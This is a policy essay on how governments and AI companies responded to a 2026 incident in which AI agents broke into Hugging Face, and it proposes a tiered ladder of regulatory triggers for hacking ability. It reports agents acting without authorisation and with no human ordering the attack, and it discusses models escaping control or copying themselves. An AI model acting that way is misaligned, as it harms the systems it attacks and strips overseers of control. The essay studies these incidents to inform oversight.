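The table measures each step in the response to AI hacking from 16 July 2026, the day of Hugging Face's disclosure.

| Date | Event | Days before or after the disclosure |
|---|---|---|
| 21 July 2023 | First voluntary commitments on AI safety testing | 1,091 before |
| August 2023 | First clear rise in polls, for concern about AI in general | About 1,075 before |
| 2 August 2025 | First binding duties on the most capable models, in the EU | 348 before |
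| 13 November 2025 | Anthropic reports that spies used Claude to hack | 245 before |
| 10 December 2025 | OpenAI warns that its next models may reach High hacking ability | 218 before |
| 5 February 2026 | OpenAI releases the first model that it treats as High | 161 before |
| 7 April 2026 | Anthropic limits access to Mythos Preview | 100 before |
| 16 July 2026 | Hugging Face discloses the break-in | 0 |
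| 4 August 2026 | Companies agree to a voluntary government review of models | 19 after |
| 29 September 2026 | Six companies sign the White House accord | 75 after |
| 16 November 2026 | California sues OpenAI | 123 after |
| 31 December 2026 | Accord's deadline for hiring auditors | 168 after |
| 31 January 2027 | Accord's deadline for minimum internal controls | 199 after |
| None by early December 2026 | Binding federal safety standard for hacking ability | – |

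General warnings about AI and hacking came earlier, but OpenAI's December 2025 warning is a useful starting point because it concerned models that were about to exist. The accord came 293 days later. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, AI hacking ability would have grown about fourfold by then. It would more than double again between the disclosure and the deadline for hiring auditors.

Governments had begun to act on AI risks before the break-in, so events did not follow a simple sequence of expert warnings, disaster and government response. The White House (2023) first announced voluntary commitments with seven companies in July 2023, and eight more joined that September. Binding duties to assess and report risks were also in force in California and Europe before the break-in. But no government, before or after it, had adopted a lasting limit on what a model with dangerous hacking ability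 may do. The Commerce Department's export controls came closest, and they lasted 18 days in June.

### The White House accord and California's lawsuit

President Trump signed the voluntary AI safety accord with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) lists independent audits and protections against models gaining unintended access to other systems among the accord's terms. Trump also planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

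The accord had no dates at first. Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*, reports that the task force responsible for it adopted a charter in mid-October. On 3 December the task force and the companies agreed that by the end of the month each company would hire an outside auditor and form an internal team to monitor the safety of its models. The minimum standards for internal controls are due by 31 January, and Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, reports January dates for board reviews too. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, points out that a company faces no penalty for missing a deadline.

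Oddly, companies have to hire auditors a month before anyone has to finish the standards that the auditors might check. An auditor hired in December could help write good standards, but it could also end up approving whatever its client already does.

*California sues OpenAI* (Los Angeles Times, November 2026) reports that the state accuses the company of endangering the public and argues that the attack on Hugging Face was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. OpenAI's account may help the state, because it shows that some staff had seen the agents' unauthorised activity in late May. The suit does not depend on a new AI law, but a court can only rule long after the event, and other developers won't know what the judgment requires of them until then.

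### What the break-ins changed

Visible incidents arguably moved people to act when years of warnings had not. Anthropic searched its old tests two days after OpenAI's admission, although it could have done so at any time. The White House brought the leading companies together within three weeks of the first disclosure. On 7 August, the Office of Senator Blunt Rochester (2026) argued in a letter that the country could not wait for "a more consequential incident" before setting federal rules for testing, containment and disclosure. The accord's promise about unintended access to other systems also looks like a direct response to the summer's incidents.

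Expert warnings, however, had produced a very similar response in the spring. In April, Anthropic announced that Mythos Preview was too good at hacking for general release. Within about a month, the Commerce Department had signed agreements to test models from Google, Microsoft and xAI before release, according to Fortune (2026), although the announcement later disappeared from its website. An executive order also set up a classified assessment of hacking ability, in which developers may give the government up to 30 days of early access. The Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) describes this scheme as voluntary, and Nolan's *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (2026) describes the review that companies accepted on 4 August the same way.

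A warning from specialists led to voluntary testing. After a break-in that made headlines, the response expanded to voluntary testing and audits, but the federal government still relied on the companies' consent.

An earlier incident also suggests that visibility is not enough. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) described an attack on real targets, and no accord followed. The attackers were people misusing Claude, which may have made the attack look like ordinary spying with a better tool. No human had ordered the attack at Hugging Face, and this difference probably explains the greater alarm more than the amount of damage does.

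The claim that earlier expert work decided which measures governments adopted fits California's kill switch well, since it came from the vetoed 2024 bill, but fits the White House accord less well. Outside testing was already among the 2023 commitments, but the accord's mix of internal controls, outside auditors and board reviews looks more like the rules for company accounts than like a capability threshold. Jay Clayton, who chairs the task force, used to run the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices those accounts. Policymakers under pressure turn to solutions they know, which need not come from AI specialists.

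The evidence best supports the least flattering reading, that the response was mostly voluntary and late. The lawsuit is the main exception. This could change, because the White House has considered giving the accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, and the new Congress may pass its own law.

All of this followed an incident that was unusually easy to learn from, because the damage was small, the cause was clear within ten days, and the developer published a long account. On the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra, one of the investigators, called it a major warning shot and possibly the last. If she is right, waiting for a worse incident before a rule takes effect means waiting for a disaster.

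### Biological weapons, a danger without a public incident

Help with biological weapons makes a useful comparison, because specialists have measured the danger and no attack with such help is publicly known.

In April 2025, researchers at the non-profit SecureBio and elsewhere published a test of practical virology problems. Virologists averaged about 22 per cent on questions in their own specialities, and OpenAI's o3 model scored about 44 per cent. The following month, Anthropic applied its ASL-3 safeguards to Claude Opus 4. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating its ChatGPT agent as having High capability in biology and added stronger filters and monitoring. Both companies acted without proof that their models could help a novice make a weapon.

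Later evidence was more reassuring. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026) describes a trial in which 153 novices attempted laboratory tasks that stood in for dangerous ones. Of those who could use AI models, 5.2 per cent completed the core sequence of tasks, against 6.6 per cent of those who had only the internet. This is evidence against the idea that the models of 2025 could turn beginners into weapon makers. But the trial could have missed a moderate benefit because so few people in either group finished, and the models have improved a great deal since.

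A sceptic could therefore call the 2025 safeguards a false alarm. If they were, they did little harm, although the filters must sometimes frustrate legitimate researchers.

A rule that took effect only after visible harm would have required no safeguards between May 2025 and December 2026, because nothing happened in those 18 months that would have triggered it. But 18 months without an attack is weak evidence about the risk of a rare catastrophe. If the chance of an attack were 10 per cent a year, there would still be an 85 per cent chance of seeing none in that period. Nor can anyone tell how much the filters contributed to the absence of attacks.

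Biology may not provide a warning shot either. In 1993 the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo sprayed anthrax bacteria over a Tokyo neighbourhood. The strain was harmless, and neighbours complained only of the smell. The authorities did not learn of this until after the cult's nerve gas attack on the city's underground two years later. A failed biological attack may go unnoticed, whereas a failed break-in leaves records that investigators can search, as Anthropic did in July.

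## Combining expert and public triggers in one rule

Biological weapons may never produce a warning shot, and years of capability testing did not prevent the break-in at Hugging Face. A rule that relies only on expert measurement or only on public alarm will miss dangers that the other would catch. A drafter can use both by allowing less burdensome, reversible steps on weak evidence and requiring strong evidence or a visible emergency for more burdensome ones.

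A voluntary Chinese framework already works roughly like this. In July 2025, the non-profit Shanghai AI Laboratory and the social enterprise Concordia AI proposed "yellow lines", which call for more protection and oversight, and "red lines", which can lead to limits on development or release. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) argues that Chinese regulators should make such policies compulsory.

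### A ladder for hacking ability

The ladder below is an example for one capability, and its deadlines are illustrative.

| Step | Evidence | Response | Who decides, and when | Appeal | Expiry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Report and test | The model completes an attack on a weakly defended test network | The developer tells the regulator and admits an outside assessor | Automatic: report in 3 days, testing finished in 21 | To the regulator; testing continues | 6 months, or when the assessor clears the model |
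| 2. Secure and restrict | The assessor cannot rule out success against a hardened network | Stronger protection for the weights; hacking functions for vetted defenders only | The assessor, within 7 days of testing; in force the next day | To the regulator, which rules in 14 days; restrictions stay on | 60 days, with one extension if the assessor justifies it |
| 3. Block | The assessor confirms the ability, and a red team defeats the safeguards | No release or further training until the developer fixes the safeguards | The head of the regulator, within 10 days | To a court, which rules in 30 days; the block stays on | 90 days; renewal needs a new finding |
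| 4. Emergency halt | A model breaks into real systems or escapes its developer's control | The developer shuts down the model and the activity involved | The head of the regulator or a named deputy, within 24 hours | Court hearing within 7 days | 14 days, unless the court extends it |

The rule should define "cannot rule out" with a number. It could require the assessor to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that the model succeeds in fewer than one run in ten. To show this, the model would have to fail 29 runs in a row. Those runs would cost about $5,000 at GPT-6.2 Astra's median price per run on AISI's hardened network. If the model succeeds in any of them, step 2 applies.

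Suppose a developer sees a new model complete the easier attack on 1 March. It reports the result by 4 March, and the assessor finishes testing on 22 March. The model has broken into the hardened network once, so the assessor reports on 29 March that it cannot rule out the ability. The restrictions begin on 30 March and would lapse on 29 May. In early May, with better supporting software, the model succeeds in most runs. The assessor confirms the ability, a red team gets past the filters on 14 May, and the regulator has until 24 May to impose a block. A court then has until 23 June to uphold or cancel it.

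The restrictions in this example start 29 days after the first result, and the block can come 84 days after it. At AISI's doubling time of 4.7 months, hacking ability would grow by about 15 per cent before the restrictions and 50 per cent before the block. The test in step 1 therefore has to be set well below the dangerous level.

Under the earlier probability rule, measures that cause greater losses require stronger evidence of danger. If a missed danger would cause a loss of 100 and restricting access causes a loss of 2, a 2 per cent chance of danger is enough to justify the restriction. A long block that causes a loss of 25 needs a 20 per cent chance. A two-week emergency halt might cause a loss of only 5, so an official could reasonably order one at about 5 per cent, provided that it ends on time.

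A model can trigger a later step before an earlier one. In 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face would have triggered the emergency step in July, before OpenAI reached its "cannot rule out" finding about Astra in August. An incident that happens before any test has raised concern is evidence that the tests are poor. The rule could require the regulator to explain publicly, within 30 days of each emergency order, why the earlier steps were not triggered.

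### Automatic and discretionary triggers

An automatic trigger works even when officials are nervous or the developer is popular, although somebody has to choose the threshold months or years in advance. Officials with discretion can respond better to surprises, but they can also delay, as WHO did for months over Ebola in 2014.

The ladder makes the first step automatic because an unnecessary test does little damage. The regulator has discretion over whether to block a model, but it has to decide by a deadline and publish its reasons. If it misses the deadline, the restrictions from step 2 should continue until it decides. Otherwise, the developer would face neither the restrictions nor a block while the regulator failed to act.

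*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) offers an unusually complete draft of an automatic rule. The developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor. For a set number of days, starting at ten and perhaps rising to 90, the developer may use that version only for safety testing. The rule applies when a model is substantially more capable than the last one to complete its wait, so nobody has to prove danger. A developer that wrongly declares a model exempt faces a penalty. In an emergency, the auditor can release one named version early to deal with a specific incident, and the body that set the standard must then confirm or revoke the exemption.

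Some triggers should only prompt officials to review their plans. Sarma and colleagues suggest revising long-range assumptions if AI systems come to automate more than half of AI research. That share would be hard to measure precisely enough to trigger a ban, but a rough estimate is enough to justify a review.

### Choosing the decision-maker

| Who decides | Main advantage | Likely failure | Partial remedy |
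|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Has the results first and can act within a day | Accepts too much risk when a rival is close | The regulator can overrule it |
| Auditor | Can judge technical evidence | Softens its findings to keep a client | The regulator assigns the auditor and pays it from a levy on developers |
| Regulator | Has authority over every developer | Gives in to political pressure, or punishes a company it dislikes | Deadlines, published reasons and a quick appeal |
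| Court | Protects developers from abuse of power | Rules too late | The order takes effect before the hearing |

Many people in the industry want auditors to review a developer's safety case, and development to stop if the auditors find it unconvincing. In *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, Westover (2026) objects that nobody yet knows how to make a convincing safety case for a model able to do serious harm. Auditors would therefore have to make ad hoc judgements under heavy commercial pressure, and companies could continue dangerous development with the auditors' approval. Westover also thinks vague standards would let auditors favour some companies.

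This is a serious objection to relying on auditors alone. It applies more to a finding that a model's safeguards are good enough than to a finding that the model has broken into a test network, which an auditor can check. Under the ladder, the assessor can therefore impose restrictions, but only a public official can impose blocks.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, now wants the government to be able to use a defined administrative process to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. This power is broader than the one in Anthropic's draft bill. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, expects disputed judgement calls under any process because the science of risk assessment is so immature. He still prefers that the government make these calls rather than companies judging their own products.

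### A finding that outsiders could not check

Experts sometimes can't publish the evidence for a danger without helping people cause it. On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet.

The companies disclosed that the flaws lie in the underlying mathematics and have always existed. They said the flaws pose no immediate threat to the public and do not affect the US post-quantum standards, newer methods designed to resist quantum computers. They did not name the affected algorithms and are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery. Both companies will move their own systems to the new standards by the first half of 2027, instead of several years later.

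#### What officials, companies and markets did

Three federal bodies, including the National Security Agency (NSA), had already revealed on 2 December that American companies had reported discovering encryption flaws, and said they saw no immediate and widespread threat. A separate NSA notice that day called the discoveries "a significant threat to cryptographic systems protecting sensitive information". According to The Rupture Brief's *Anthropic and OpenAI Say the Encryption Flaws Their Models Found Have Always* (2026), Reuters could not immediately reconcile the two notices.

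They may both be right, because some secrets have to be kept for decades. *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reports the NSA's warning that adversaries are already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment bought today may be impossible to secure later. An attack that nobody can carry out this year could still expose this year's messages. A rule that waited for visible harm would be almost useless here, because a spy who reads intercepted messages has a strong reason to hide it.

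The NSA told operators of national security systems to switch to post-quantum cryptography faster. Eight large technology companies, including Apple, Google and Microsoft, publicly backed its advice, according to *NSA Announcement to Accelerate Move to Post-Quantum Cryptography* (Kelley, 2026). *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) also describes a push for "crypto-agility", the ability to replace one algorithm with another quickly.

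Investors had less information about Bitcoin, because the companies had not said whether the type of mathematics it relies on was safe or weak. The Rupture Brief reports that Bitcoin's price rose by about 3 per cent on 5 December but lost the gain by mid-afternoon.

The US government acted on what the companies reported, but outsiders could not confirm the discoveries because the companies have restricted access to their findings. Two rival companies both found weaknesses, which is some corroboration, though they did not say whether they had found the same ones.

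Keeping the details secret did relatively little harm in this case, because the remedy is to move to the new standards whichever algorithm is weak, and organisations can do that without the details. Secrecy would do more harm if each victim needed the details to repair its own system, as with most software flaws. It also makes the companies harder to hold to account. They say they reported the weaknesses "promptly", but without dates nobody outside can work out the recognition lag.

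#### Proof without a recipe

In July, by contrast, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described attacks on two algorithms in detail. One was HAWK, a signature scheme that nobody had deployed. The findings did not affect any system in use.

Such a result can be easy to check. As *some notes about anthropics new results* (2026) explains, the HAWK attack runs in a few hours against a weakened version of the scheme, so anyone with the code can confirm that it recovers keys. Subtler improvements are harder to check. A computer can verify a formal proof, but a human expert may still have to confirm that the theorem states the right thing.

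When the method has to stay secret, an outside cryptographer could create a new key and ask the company to recover it. Success would show that the attack works without revealing how. It would also reveal which algorithm is weak, so the challenge might have to take place in front of only a few people with security clearance. If the attack is still only theoretical, named experts could review it in confidence and publish a statement of what they checked.

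The same approach suits hacking tests. An official can choose a network that the model has never seen, watch the test, and publish the result, the time taken and the cost, but not how the attack was done. Legislators can understand a report like this, and it gives criminals little help.

A rule should also require the developer to give the regulator a full, dated record and publish a hash of it on the same day. The hash reveals nothing about the contents, but anyone can later use it to check that the developer hasn't altered the record. The regulator could review every six months whether the details still need to be secret.

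### Preparing for a warning shot

A proposal on LessWrong, an online forum where many people write about AI risk, compares reactive and proactive if-then plans. The reactive plans require proof of harm before anyone acts, while the proactive ones require evidence that a problem is worth the effort of preventing.

| Danger | Reactive trigger | Proactive trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | A weapon that provably required AI has done substantial harm | In a controlled trial, people with AI succeed at a critical task and people without it fail |
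| AI that improves itself | A system has provably improved itself faster than its makers could have, and beaten the best existing models | A system shows many of the skills needed to automate AI research |
| AI that spreads by itself | An uncontrolled system is sustaining itself and has done significant harm | A system shows many of the skills needed to survive and copy itself |

It would be easy to persuade most governments to adopt the reactive versions, but there is a substantial chance that the first case would be an unacceptable catastrophe. The proactive versions cost money before anyone knows whether the danger is real, because somebody has to build and run the tests. The first response they require can be modest, such as a larger and more realistic study.

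A statute can include both triggers, with the reactive one as a backstop for dangers that the tests miss. The word "provably" should be removed, though, because reasonable suspicion should be enough to justify a two-week halt.

The backstop is useful only if the response is ready. In *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, Leicht (2026) expects governments to try to slow AI at some point, perhaps because harmful incidents keep happening. He argues that specialists need to work out the mechanisms now, or policymakers will later choose a flawed one. Some campaigners already have plans for such a moment. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) would lobby the federal government for a pause or a sharp slowdown if an incident about ten times as severe as the Hugging Face break-in happened within six months.

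Preparation should go further than a draft bill. A legislature can pass the emergency power in advance, as in the ladder, so that an incident activates an existing law. The regulator can keep template orders on file, hold a 24-hour contact for each developer, and practise a shutdown every year. Zhang and colleagues explain that developers who follow the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose models have to define at least one level of risk above anything current models have reached, and estimate when models will reach it. These estimates give officials some time to prepare.

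Investigators also need access while the evidence is fresh. The European code gives developers two days to report serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and five days to report serious cybersecurity breaches. The code does not treat a report as an admission of wrongdoing, which makes it less risky for developers to be honest. Air accident investigators similarly look for causes and leave blame to the courts. Under international rules, they normally issue a preliminary report within 30 days. An AI investigator with the same deadline could tell other developers what to fix while they still remember the incident. It could publish everything except working attack code.

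### What a delay achieves

A trigger can fire on time and still accomplish little. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns from large amounts of text. Lotz (2026) reported in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* that neither an incident nor a credible fear of one had prompted the delay. Anthropic had adopted a higher standard of security and alignment than it could yet meet, so its trigger was a gap in its safeguards.

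The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled the effect on when dangerous capabilities arrive. Lifland reports a median delay of only two to three days, which he thinks is slightly too low. The main assumption is that Anthropic's other research continues. Its staff can keep improving their methods during the six weeks, so they may recover most of the lost time once pretraining starts.

In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the group's forecasters also thought that, without a deliberate slowdown, AI able to replace the best human researchers would probably arrive in 2027. *AI Takeoff* (ronbodkin, 2026) adapts the group's model. When AI's judgement about which results matter in practice improves a sixth as fast, the date at which AI outperforms top experts moves from June 2027 to February 2029. Because one assumption can move that date by 20 months,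 "two to three days" is best read as a rough estimate.

The estimates are more useful for comparing measures. Most of those below concern waiting periods, during which a company may not use a new model for research on improving later ones. Amodei recommends 60 to 90 days and has promised 14 days as an experiment.

| Measure | Estimated delay | What it delays | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | 2–3 days | Dangerous capabilities | Lifland |
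| 14-day wait for each new model | About 2 weeks | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | About 2 months | Full automation of AI research | Lifland |
| 60–90-day wait for each new model | 3.5–5 months | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | Lifland |
| 15% cap on computing for capabilities research, from January 2027 | About a year | Very rapid AI-driven progress | AI Futures Project |

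Using the same group's model, Gould and Bostock (2026) found in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. Waiting periods have a limited effect because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind the one being held back. The cap has a larger effect because it slows the research itself. Larsen and Dean (2026), who estimated the cap's effect in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, call their estimate rough.

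The number of days is a poor way to judge Anthropic's delay, however, because its stated purpose was to protect one model. Thieves can't steal weights that don't exist yet, so six weeks of security work before training could protect the model from its first day. Amodei also calls six weeks "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Westover argues more generally that a company makes coordination easier by making a real sacrifice now, because rivals have little reason to believe a promise to stop later. A commenter on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026) pointed out that Anthropic was also moving a significant number of researchers to safety work.

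Another commenter there asked whether the delay was just a normal gap between training runs. Outsiders can't currently tell. Larsen and Dean's proposal would help, because companies would regularly disclose how they use their computing power and an independent auditor would verify the figures. A rule that imposes a delay should also list the work the developer must finish during it, and end the delay when an assessor confirms that the work is done.

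### Gaming, permanence and development abroad

Developers will adapt to any ladder that costs them money. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, reply that a developer could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. Such a model would predict ordinary text worse, and so appear weaker than it was. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that the measure also leaves out whatever a model learns later, during reinforcement learning.

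This kind of gaming is harder when any one of several measures can trigger a step. A simpler way to cheat is to avoid the test. Westover warns that blocking models for risky behaviour discourages companies from running them on tasks where they might behave badly. The ladder therefore has to require tests on fixed dates, with a penalty for missing them.

The fear that early steps will become permanent rules has some basis, since legislatures do renew temporary measures out of habit. Expiry dates help if renewal requires a new finding, because the restriction then ends unless officials do the work to keep it. What happened to the endangerment finding suggests that governments can also remove expert triggers quite quickly.

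Disagreement is stronger over long pauses. *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump* (wolajacy, 2026) argues that investment drives much of AI's progress and that a pause would probably end the boom, which would be hard to restart. *Live disagreements with people around me* (KatjaGrace, 2026) finds it implausible that people would forget about a technology this valuable, and considers too little regulation far more dangerous than too much. Both may be partly right, because investors could leave for years and still come back. Neither argument is a strong objection to a 60-day restriction on one model's hacking functions.

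The last objection is that a trigger in one country only moves development to another. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues reply in *How to pace the US frontier* (2026) that slower American progress would also slow China, because the American models whose outputs Chinese companies could train on would be less capable, and there would be less worth stealing. Mowshowitz agrees with Amodei, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), that the United States has other ways to restrain China and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

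That answer works for short delays. Amodei himself says the American lead is rarely more than 6 to 12 months, and Lifland believes that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, which no country could manage alone. A national ladder can still include all of its early steps, because reporting and testing hardly slow a developer, and better security protects the lead by making models harder to steal. But a rival gains a little on every day that a block lasts. A drafter could require the regulator to estimate the foreign lead each time it renews a block, and to seek a matching commitment abroad before the lead runs out.
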